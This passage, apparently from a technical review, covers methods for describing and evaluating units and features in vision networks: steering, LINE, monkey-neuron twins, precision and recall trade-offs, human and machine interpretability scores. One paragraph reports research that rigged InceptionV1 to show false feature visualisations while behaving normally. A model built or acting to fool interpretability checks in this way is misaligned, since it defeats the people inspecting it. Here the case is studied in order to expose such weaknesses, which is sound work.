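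To check that the descriptions depended on the feature, the researchers added random directions of the same length to Gemma 3. The score fell to 43.9 per cent, slightly worse than chance. The language model can still invent things. Given a blank picture and no added direction, the largest version of Gemma 3 described a stylised bird in flight. Smaller versions correctly reported white space, although larger models generally gave better descriptions when steered.

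Steering helps avoid captions that describe something that often appears alongside what the feature responds to. For one feature, the caption based on pictures was "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the steered description was of thin, intertwined branches with small berries. The feature seems to respond to branches, and birds often sit on them. The researchers examined the 300 features in each system for which steering most outperformed captions at locating the active region. For InternVL3, 125 of the captions described an animal where steering had described a background. These features were selected because they favoured steering, so they don't show how common the mistake is overall.

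A simpler remedy is to cover the inactive parts of each picture instead of adding a heat map. This reduced the number of these mistakes from 125 to 19, while adding steering to the heat maps reduced it only to 117. For InternVL3, this method also improved the captions on three of the four quality measures. On the fourth, the comparison with random photographs, the score fell from 77.5 to 76.8 per cent. For Gemma 3 that score fell further, from 79.1 to 72.3 per cent.

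For a large catalogue, steering may be most useful as a check. Captions scored higher on most measures when the steered description of the same feature had a similar meaning, so a cataloguer could accept those captions and spend more time on the others. A steered description also takes about a fifth as much computation as a caption based on five pictures, and no one has to search for the pictures. However, steering needs a vision network already connected to a language model, so it can't be used on InceptionV1.

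Ferrando and colleagues also combined the methods to build something close to a catalogue. For each of the 7,690 directions in one layer that were ever active, they kept the best of the three descriptions, then discarded the descriptions that scored poorly. This left about 5,000 entries, covering 65 per cent of those directions.

### Neurons in a monkey's visual system

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used a similar procedure for real neurons. They studied 438 neurons from V1, the first visual area of a macaque's cortex, and 205 from V4, an intermediate area. Because a monkey can't look at a million pictures, they used a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network trained on recordings to predict that neuron's response.

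The twin predicted which 15 ImageNet pictures would excite the neuron most and, if the neuron had enough background activity, which 15 would suppress it most. A language model wrote a detailed caption for every picture, then condensed each set of captions into a short hypothesis. An image generator drew new pictures from the hypothesis, and a program shifted, rotated and resized them to suit the neuron.

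For 96.1 per cent of the neurons in each area, the best of these pictures produced a stronger predicted response than 95 per cent of natural pictures. When the researchers adjusted random pictures in the same way, only 8.8 per cent of V4 neurons and 8.1 per cent of V1 neurons reached that level. The descriptions therefore capture something that excites the neuron in nearly every case. But the test uses only the best picture for each neuron, and the responses are the twin's predictions, not new recordings.

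Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6 per cent of the V4 neurons tested but only 56.6 per cent of those in V1. V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles and scales, which are hard to describe precisely and hard for an image generator to produce on request. The early layers of InceptionV1 are likely to have the same problem, and giving the preferred angle as a number would be more useful there than writing a longer sentence. The study also suggests adding a description of what suppresses a unit, which most automatic methods leave out.

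### One neuron, two entries

Zaigrajew and colleagues published every round of the LINE run on neuron 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places. The record shows how a catalogue entry chosen from a fixed list can differ from one based on experiments.

The best match among the ImageNet categories was "pool table", with a score of 0.88. Dumbbells scored 0.72 and barbells 0.62. A cheap method that keeps only the best label would produce this entry:

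> Pool table.

In the second round, the language model guessed that these objects shared a flat surface, but pictures of flat surfaces scored only 0.11. In the third, it proposed weightlifting, which scored 1.46. The remaining rounds found nothing better. "Bar" scored 0.10 and "iron" 0.23, and two rounds were wasted on dumbbells and barbells, which the program had already tested. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. An entry that kept these results could read:

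> Weightlifting (1.46). Responds less to pool tables (0.88), dumbbells (0.72) and barbells (0.62), and little to iron (0.23), flat surfaces (0.11) or bars (0.10).

The second entry took about seven minutes. It corrects the label, and its low scores are evidence against some simpler explanations, such as that the neuron detects any long metal bar. This evidence is weak because each score comes from five generated pictures, and the generator may have drawn an abstract idea like "flat surface" badly.

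Neither entry explains the pool tables. They excite the neuron more than dumbbells do, so the neuron may be polysemantic, or it may respond to something that gyms and games rooms have in common. LINE kept exploring weightlifting because it had the highest score, and its official output is that single word. An agent that can edit pictures could investigate further by removing the table from a picture of a games room, or the weights from a picture of a gym, and measuring the neuron's response again.

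### Costs and kinds of evidence

The table compares the methods by the resources they need per unit, what limits their vocabulary, and whether their evidence comes from correlation or intervention. Generating or editing a picture intervenes on the input and shows what activates a unit. Steering intervenes inside the network, so it shows what the unit's activity conveys to the language model. What activates a unit usually matches what its activity conveys, but the two can differ.

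| Method | Cost per unit | Vocabulary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Small share of one run over labelled pictures | Labelled concepts | Correlation |
| Compositional Explanations, INVERT | The same, plus a search for formulas | Combinations of labels | Correlation |
| CLIP-Dissect | About 0.06 seconds | Any list the user supplies | Correlation |
| Linear explanations | Small share of one run over pictures, plus fitting the weights | Weighted sums of listed concepts | Correlation |
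| MILAN | One caption, after training the captioning model | Free text, shaped by the training descriptions | Correlation |
| DnD | Several captions and a few generated pictures | Free text | Correlation, then generated pictures |
| MAIA | Up to 25 rounds of experiments in *AnyBottle* | Free text | Intervention: generated and edited pictures |
| LINE | About 6 to 9 minutes of processor time | Free text, if the generator can draw it | Intervention: generated pictures |
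| Steering | One language-model answer | Free text | Intervention inside the network |
| Steering with pictures | One answer about five pictures, plus a share of the search for them | Free text | Correlation and intervention |

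## Testing whether a description is right

Labelling a neuron "weightlifting" implies a prediction about every picture. The neuron should fire when a picture shows weightlifting, fire weakly when the match is partial, and not fire otherwise. Most tests check only part of this prediction, so a description can do well on one test and badly on another.

### What a description has to predict

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat a description as an approximation of the function that turns a picture into an activation. To show how a score can miss errors, they imagine a neuron that fires only for pets, with a test set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

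Recall is the share of the pictures activating the neuron that fit the description. Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. The curve researchers used "recall" for what this report calls precision, the share of curves that a neuron detects. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table adds F1 and correlation to the three scores in the original example.

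| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | undefined |

"Animal" has perfect recall although it is too broad, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision although they are too narrow. "Pet" alone scores highest on the other measures. Correlation is undefined for "animal" because the description fits all six pictures and so doesn't distinguish those that activate the neuron from those that don't.

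Real units fire at many strengths, unlike the imaginary neuron, which is either on or off. A good description of the curve detector 3b:379 would also predict its weak responses, which are far more common than its strong ones.

### Four kinds of test

The most direct test is to predict activations from the description. A person or program reads the description and predicts the unit's activation on pictures that nobody used to write it. The score is the correlation between the predictions *c* and the real activations *a* over *n* pictures:

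*r* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − μₐ)(*c*ᵢ − μ꜀) / (σₐσ꜀)

Here μ is an average and σ a standard deviation. *NeuronScope* (2026) defines the score this way for language models. For pictures, SigLIP can supply the predictions by scoring how well the description fits each picture. Correlation ignores overall scale, so predictions that are all half the true value can still score 1.

A simpler test measures only how well a label predicts whether the unit is active. Meissen and colleagues took up to 100 pictures that activated each SAE direction and 100 that did not, and asked GPT-4.1 which of them fitted the label. With the best settings for faces, precision averaged 73.4 per cent and recall 69.2 per cent. The test is repeatable enough to detect a difference of 0.6 percentage points in F1 between two ways of labelling the faces. However, GPT-4.1 also wrote the labels, so if it used a word in an unusual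 sense, it may read the word the same way when it judges the pictures, while a human reader would not.

CoSy, which Zaigrajew and colleagues used to compare LINE with other methods, checks whether generated pictures of a description activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do. This works for anything the generator can draw, but it doesn't reveal what else activates the unit. Pictures of dogs would activate the pet neuron, so "dog" would score as well as "pet". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* finds that tests based on generated pictures favour descriptions that are too specific. This may partly explain why LINE's labels had an AUC of 0.95 but a correlation of only 0.047 on real photographs.

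In the usual human test, raters look at the pictures that activate a unit most strongly and say whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, and only for the strongest activations. Raters would accept "animal" for a neuron that responds only to pets, because they never see the animals, such as bears, that don't activate it.

### How the strongest examples mislead

The examples that activate a unit most strongly can also suggest a meaning the unit doesn't have. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the language model BERT using sentences from four collections. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as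 a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one collection would have written a confident description that failed on the others.

To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

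The annotators also saw sentences that scored highest along random directions, which give each neuron an arbitrary weight. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of these 33 sets, about the same share as for real neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the pattern changes from one dataset to the next. They recommend testing every description on several datasets.

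*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports that pictures selected for strongly activating a random combination of neurons in a vision network looked as coherent as those selected for a single neuron, including in a network trained on handwritten digits. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* counted how many labelled concepts the neurons of AlexNet matched, and found significantly fewer after replacing the neurons with random combinations of them. Single neurons in such networks therefore match human concepts better than random combinations do, but a page of similar-looking pictures is weak evidence that a particular neuron matches a concept.

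### What feature visualisation can hide

Feature visualisation doesn't depend on a collection of pictures, but it also shows only what excites a unit most. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 to show how misleading feature visualisation can be. They added a small classifier that tells photographs from synthesised images with 99.5 per cent accuracy, and used it as a switch, so that a unit could respond to feathers in photographs but produce a picture of a doughnut during feature visualisation. When they gave every unit in the last layer the wrong visualisation, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

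Few cataloguers will face a sabotaged network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the original one. They compared each layer's response to photographs of a category with its response to the visualisation of that category's output unit. A score of 1 means the responses were as similar as those to two photographs of the same category, and 0 means they were no more similar than those to photographs of different categories. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes a synthesised cat very differently from a photographed one in most of its layers. The test covers only the last layer's units, so it doesn't cast the same doubt on the curve detectors, for which photographs and drawings led to the same description as feature visualisation.

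They also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a unit's extremes. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 100, and we know which images produce the minimum and the maximum. Guessing 50 for every other image is never wrong by more than 50. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because another network could have the same extremes and behave differently in between. Visualisations can still be good clues in practice, and the researchers recommend using them to form hypotheses and using other evidence to confirm those hypotheses.

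### Asking people about more than the top pictures

Testing a description over the whole range of activations with human raters is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues paid 0.4 cents per judgement in their 2025 crowdsourcing study. At that rate, asking three people about each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would cost $600 per description. A small random sample is cheaper but often misses rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1 photograph in 1,000, a sample of 90 has a 91 per cent chance of containing none.

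The researchers used importance sampling, which picks informative photographs more often and then corrects for the resulting bias. SigLIP first estimates how well the description fits each photograph. The program picks photographs with a probability *q* roughly proportional to |*ā* × *c̄*|, where *ā* is the unit's activation and *c̄* is SigLIP's estimate, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. It then weights each result by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability under ordinary random sampling. This gave similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the photographs.

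Rater error was the other problem. On photographs with known labels, individual raters were wrong 13 per cent of the time. For a concept in 1 photograph in 1,000, this would produce about 130 false sightings per 1,000 photographs and at most one true one. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a starting probability. If that probability is 1 per cent, two raters who both say yes raise it only to 31 per cent:

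(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

If SigLIP's estimate sets the starting probability at 50 per cent, the same two votes raise it to 98 per cent. Starting from these estimates reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

The main study tested descriptions from five methods for 100 neurons in a late layer of each of two networks. For each description, two people rated each of 90 photographs. Testing all 1,000 descriptions cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the improvements. That is 72 cents per description, about as much as having MAIA write one, which cost 65 cents for a ResNet-50 neuron and $1.16 for a vision transformer neuron.

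The first two columns of results start from a probability of 1 per cent for every photograph. The last column averages these results with those that start from SigLIP's estimates.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Overall average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.122 |
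| DnD | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

The researchers think that methods based on language models did worse than linear explanations because these methods focus on the strongest examples, which can make their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of those descriptions varies more between neurons.

The lead of linear explanations is less certain than it looks from the overall average. SigLIP helped to write the linear explanations, choose the photographs and set the starting probabilities, so the test may have favoured descriptions that SigLIP handles well. In the first two columns, where SigLIP does not set the starting probabilities, the gap between first and second place is only slightly larger than its standard error. The researchers also expect language models to do better on SAE directions, which are less often polysemantic, so the ranking might differ there.

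All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.195 means that a description accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rater error and the restriction to one concept per description partly explain this. In an automatic version of the test, using an average of 1.8 concepts per linear explanation raised the correlation on the transformer from 0.30 to 0.35.

### When a feature is rare

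Even an accurate description can be a poor way to find a rare feature. Suppose a feature occurs in 1 image in 1,000, and a unit detects it perfectly. The unit's description fits 95 per cent of the images that contain the feature (its sensitivity, or recall) and excludes 99 per cent of the images that don't (its specificity). On a balanced test, with equal numbers of both kinds of image, the description is right 97 per cent of the time.

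Now apply it to 100,000 ordinary images. Of the 100 that contain the feature, the description picks 95. It also picks 1 per cent of the other 99,900, or 999 images. Only 95 of the 1,094 images it picks contain the feature, which is 8.7 per cent. For a feature with frequency *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*,

precision = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)]

| Frequency of the feature | Precision | F1 |
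|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 (balanced test) | 99.0% | 0.97 |
| 1 in 10 | 91.3% | 0.93 |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 0.65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

How much this matters depends on how someone uses the catalogue. Recall is still 95 per cent, so the description will usually fit when a reader sees the unit fire and looks up its entry. But precision is so low that if a reader uses the description to predict which images will activate the unit, more than nine in ten of those predictions will be wrong.

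A balanced test with 100 inactive images can't reveal the problem. A description with 99 per cent specificity has a 37 per cent chance of classifying all 100 correctly. Raising specificity to 99.9 per cent would increase precision from 8.7 to 49 per cent for the feature in this example, but researchers can hardly distinguish the two descriptions with a test of this size. For rare features, they need thousands of inactive images and should weight the results by how often the unit fires in practice.

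### Testing the scores

Researchers can check a score by making a correct description worse and seeing whether the score falls. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 scores this way. One check makes the description too narrow by removing half of the pictures it fits. The other makes it too broad, doubling the number of pictures it fits by adding random ones. Only five scores reliably fell in both checks: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity (which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages) and AUPRC, which summarises precision at every level of recall.

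Most of the failures involve rare features. Suppose a unit fires on 1 picture in 1,000, and its description fits all of those pictures and as many others. The unit doesn't fire on half of the pictures the description fits, yet the description's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive pictures, is 99.95 per cent. CoSy's AUC has the opposite fault and barely falls when a description is too narrow. Poor sampling can also undermine a good metric. Correlation failed the check for broad descriptions when half the test examples came from the top 0.2 per cent of activations.

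Passing both checks doesn't prove that a score is good, so the researchers also tested the scores on units with known functions, such as the category units in a network's last layer. They measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation did best, with an average of 0.88, while recall reached only 0.67.

Even a sound score can mislead if the answers can be guessed from the test examples without the description. Chen (October 2026) reported in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that this happens in several public test sets for language models. In one common test, a language model acting as judge sees a short text with some words marked and is asked whether those words fit the description of an SAE direction. In a set covering 500 directions in the language model GPT-2 small, the software had cut most of the activating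 texts so that the most strongly activating word was in the middle. A rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the middle word is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the judges that read the description.

Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on this reconstruction, and it scored 0.969. The study shows that a score of 0.838 is not enough to establish that a description is right, though it does not show that the judges used these shortcuts or that the shortcuts changed which directions ranked highest. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can reach without the description, and cutting texts at random positions. On texts cut this way, one judge's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331. When Chen swapped the descriptions between directions, the correlation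 fell to 0.013.

Testing a unit with another unit's description would also be useful for images, because it would expose units that respond to the look of generated pictures. In CoSy, the pictures of the description are all generated and the controls are all photographs, so any description could score well for such a unit.

A further check compares a trained network with one that has random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of several sizes and on randomised copies of them. In many cases, descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, although the gap was wider in small models. Both sets of descriptions may be right, since directions in the random networks often responded to one or a few words, which is easy to describe.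 So a high score can show that a description fits a unit without showing that the network learned anything from training.

*Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) compared a vision network before and after training on video and sound. The trained network had units with a strong preference for 10 of 34 action categories, up from 1 before training. This measure doesn't test written descriptions, so it doesn't show whether description scores for vision networks would also differ between trained and untrained networks.

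### How errors add up

An explanation of a network's behaviour usually relies on several catalogue entries. If 90 per cent of entries are correct and errors are independent, the probability that five entries are all correct is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

| Entries that are right | 5 entries | 10 entries | 20 entries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

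For five entries to be all right 90 per cent of the time, each needs to be right 97.9 per cent of the time.

Errors in a real catalogue are unlikely to be independent. If a cataloguer copies one description to five members of a family, the five descriptions may be right or wrong together. An explanation that uses all five then has close to a 90 per cent chance of being sound, but a single mistake affects every explanation that uses the family, so it makes sense to test shared descriptions more carefully than others.

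Testing every entry also helps, even if the test is imperfect. Suppose 90 per cent of entries are correct, and a test rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the correct ones. Among the entries that pass, 97.7 per cent are correct, and the chance that five entries are all correct rises from 59 to 89 per cent. The cataloguer would have to redo one entry in eight, and more than a third of those would already have been correct.

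## How much of a network people can understand unit by unit

A cataloguer can describe a unit briefly only if the pictures that excite it have something recognisable in common. To find out how often they do, researchers have shown people a unit's example pictures and, without asking for a written description, tested whether they can predict its response to new ones. Three linked studies measured this for several hundred neurons in 2023, tens of millions of neurons in 2024, and about 6,000 learned directions in 2026.

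### Choosing between two pictures

Because there is no agreed definition of an "interpretable" unit, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) measures interpretability from people's judgements. In the usual test, a participant sees the nine pictures that excite a unit most and the nine that excite it least. Two new pictures appear beside them, one from each end of the unit's range, and the participant picks the one they think excites the unit more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

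In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this test to find out whether larger networks are easier to understand. This seemed plausible because a larger network has more neurons and less need for superposition, and because networks trained on more pictures make decisions more like people's. The nine networks they tested ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million pictures and others on 400 million.

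The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. Across this and a follow-up experiment, they tested 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks that participants were paying attention.

People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved their accuracy. No network was easier to understand than InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Synthesised images helped less than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers tried both.

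A score of 80 per cent overstates how often participants know the answer, because they still guess correctly half the time when they don't. If they know the answer in a share *k* of trials and guess in the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.8, so *k* is 0.6, or 60 per cent of trials. The researchers picked a layer first and then a unit within it, so a narrow layer counted as much as a wide one and the score is not quite an average over the network's units. With 30 answers per unit, a unit whose true score is 80 per cent will often get a measured score anywhere from 73 to 87 per cent.

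### When the pictures are less extreme

The choice is easiest when the two new pictures come from the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with pictures from around the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation, paired with equally moderate pictures from the low end. Accuracy dropped sharply between the extremes and the 99th percentile, even though a picture at that percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. With synthesised examples, accuracy fell almost to chance. The units people found easiest with extreme pictures were not reliably the ones they understood with moderate pictures.

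*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a more encouraging pattern for SAE directions in language models. The highest-scoring directions stayed easy to interpret across the whole range of activations, while the others became much harder as activations weakened. A high score may therefore be more informative about a learned direction than about a neuron, although the two studies used different tasks and networks.

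The harder test would be unfair if a unit's moderate activations came from a different feature than its strongest ones. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because activations tail off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. But they show this for 15 units of InceptionV1, which was not one of the two networks in the harder test. A smooth curve also doesn't rule out a second feature, since cats and cars could activate the same neuron over overlapping ranges.

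The drop may also be due as much to the examples as to the units. Participants always saw the pictures that activated a unit most strongly, even when the test pictures activated it only moderately. For example, the curve detector 3b:379 responds weakly to curves that are too flat or slightly turned, and nobody could learn this from its strongest examples alone. Showing people examples from the whole range of activation might raise their scores.

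### A program in place of people

Testing every unit in a network with human participants is too expensive. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which replaces the participants with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity tuned to match human judgements.

Let *E*⁺ be the nine pictures that excite the unit most and *E*⁻ the nine that excite it least. The program calculates *s*(*q*, *E*), the average similarity between a new picture *q* and the pictures in a set *E*. It then measures how much more *q* resembles the exciting examples than the others:

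Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻)

If *q*⁺ is the new picture that excites the unit more and *q*⁻ the one that excites it less, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

*p* = σ(α[Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)])

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, which is 0.5 when *z* is zero, and α controls how quickly the probability rises. The MIS is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of new pictures.

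Suppose *q*⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the exciting examples and 0.35 to the others, while *q*⁻ has 0.33 and 0.38. Then Δ(*q*⁺) is 0.15, Δ(*q*⁻) is −0.05, and the difference is 0.20. The researchers report an α of 0.16. Multiplying by 0.16 could never give a score above 0.66, because DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so they probably divided by it instead. In that case *p* is σ(1.25), or 0.78.

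The program's only information about a unit is which pictures excite it, and it never names what those pictures share. Even so, its scores agree closely with people's, with a correlation of 0.80 across the units in the 2023 data. Because the human scores include random variation, even a perfect program could reach only about 0.82.

Because the researchers had fitted α to 5 per cent of the units in the same data, they also made predictions about new units. From each of two networks, they selected the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, leaving out units that people had already judged. A further 236 participants took the two-picture test. They did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard, with a correlation of 0.85.

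A network's average score is easier to predict than the scores of its individual units. The MIS correlated with the human averages at 0.98. Versions based on two older similarity measures did too, although their correlations for individual units were only about 0.5 and 0.7. A score that ranks networks correctly can therefore be a poor guide to which entries in a catalogue need more work.

### The tail of opaque units

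Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They left out each network's first and last layers, and units whose activation was the same for every picture. The average score for each network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91.

The clearest units scored about 0.95 in almost every network, so most of the difference between networks came from their least clear units. In the networks whose scores varied most, one group of units resembled those in other networks, while a second group scored only slightly above 0.5, which means their strongest examples revealed almost nothing about their behaviour. The four most variable networks were ResMLP and gMixer models, which combine information from different parts of a picture without convolutions or a transformer's attention mechanism.

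A small difference in average score can therefore mean a large difference in the number of units that nobody can describe from examples. The table shows this for an invented network of 10,000 units, in which clear units score 0.92 and opaque ones 0.52.

| Average score | Share of opaque units | Opaque units |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.91 | 2.5% | 250 |
| 0.88 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.84 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 0.80 | 30% | 3,000 |

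Real scores are more spread out than this, and many networks have no separate opaque group. But the example shows why a cataloguer needs the distribution of scores and not just the average.

Networks that classify photographs more accurately tend to have a lower average MIS, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6, but the trade-off is not strict. One version of ResNet-50 classified 81.2 per cent of photographs correctly and had an average MIS of 0.901. InceptionV1 had an only slightly higher average, 0.908, and classified 69.2 per cent correctly.

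The researchers saw a similar pattern while training a ResNet-50. Its average MIS jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to understand. Some units with large drops in score fit this explanation.

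Within a network, scores start high, dip in the first fifth of the layers, rise through most of the rest and fall again near the end. Wider layers also tend to score higher, as superposition would predict. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation with width is 0.94 for averages over many layers but only about 0.25 for individual layers, so a layer's width is a poor guide to how hard that layer will be to catalogue.

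### Getting the right answer by elimination

Participants in the two-picture test can find the right answer by recognising what does not excite the unit. This weakness affects both the human scores and the MIS. In an example from Colin and colleagues, the pictures that excite a neuron least suggest that it does not detect corn. Participants can rule out the test picture that resembles these without knowing what the neuron does detect.

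To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the nine pictures that most excite a unit with pictures from the middle of its range, which reveal little about what it detects. If the test measured only understanding of what excites a unit, people should have scored 50 per cent. They scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (1,840 trials). Both results are too far above 50 per cent to be due to chance.

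Since elimination helps more with some networks than others, the original scores can't be compared directly. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and find that the order reverses, with ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 above its own. But subtraction doesn't account for a network with a higher baseline having less room to improve. If people understand a unit in a share *k* of trials and succeed at the baseline rate in the rest, *k* is (0.83 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 57.5 per cent, for ResNet-50 and 56.9 per cent for ViT-B/32. The control therefore removes the evidence that ResNet-50 is clearer, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is.

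Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that elimination is one of two ways to solve the task. Knowing what suppresses a unit can be useful, but "not corn" fits too many units to work as a catalogue entry.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong picture. In both, participants saw a synthesised image for one SAE direction, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heat maps of where it is active. In one task they then clicked where they expected the direction to be active in a new photograph, and in the other they wrote a short description of what it represents.

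The researchers tested directions from the last layer of six vision transformers. To compare directions with similar roles, they took one photograph for each of 559 broad categories and selected the three directions that contributed most to each network's classification of that photograph. Some directions were selected more than once, so there were between 545 and 1,305 distinct directions per network, or about 5,900 in all. The analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people.

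A click's score depends on how active the direction is at that point. Let *p* be the share of the photograph with lower activity than the clicked point, and *m* the share with lower activity than the photograph's average. The score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* < *m*, and otherwise *s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.7, a click at *p* = 0.94 scores 0.90 and one at *p* = 0.35 scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 marks a point of average activity, although Colin and colleagues treat it as chance. Random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5*m*, which is 0.40 here.

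The researchers scored descriptions in two ways. "Plausibility" is how similar a description is to the most active parts of the nine photographs, as measured by CLIP. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.19 for descriptions paired with the wrong direction. "Agreement" is how similar different people's descriptions of the same direction are. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The last column of the table shows scores for the same clicks, recalculated using heat maps from a different method, HSIC.

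| Network | Location score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | Location score (HSIC) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 0.738 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 0.649 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 0.724 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 0.722 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 0.578 |

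ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of pictures and serve as a starting point for many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, on location, plausibility and agreement.

The evidence is stronger for some foundation models than for others. With the HSIC heat maps, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 0.063 to 0.014, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtake ViT-S. DINOv2 and SigLIP remain well behind ViT-B under both methods. The supervised networks may have had an advantage, because the experiment used ImageNet photographs and selected directions by their contribution to ImageNet categories. The result might differ for directions that matter in other tasks, or for earlier layers.

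Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for location and agreement. Someone cataloguing units by hand could make the same mistake, so each entry needs stronger evidence than the cataloguer's confidence.

Networks tended to score higher when their directions' activity was concentrated in small areas of a picture. This concentration was the best predictor of a network's scores, with a correlation of 0.91 for location, probably because a small active area gives people something specific to look at. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, scored much higher than DINOv2 on location.

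Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between these scores and how well the networks perform other tasks. That doesn't contradict the results for 835 networks, because with only six networks, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.8 to be significant. For classification, the correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60, similar to those in the larger study.

### From a score to a catalogue entry

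A high two-picture score means that the pictures that excite a unit most look alike and differ from those that excite it least. All the pictures in the 2024 test came from the 200 at each end of a unit's range, or about 0.03 per cent of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, so the score doesn't measure how the unit responds to the rest. The score also doesn't show that the network has learned anything, since an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depended on colour.

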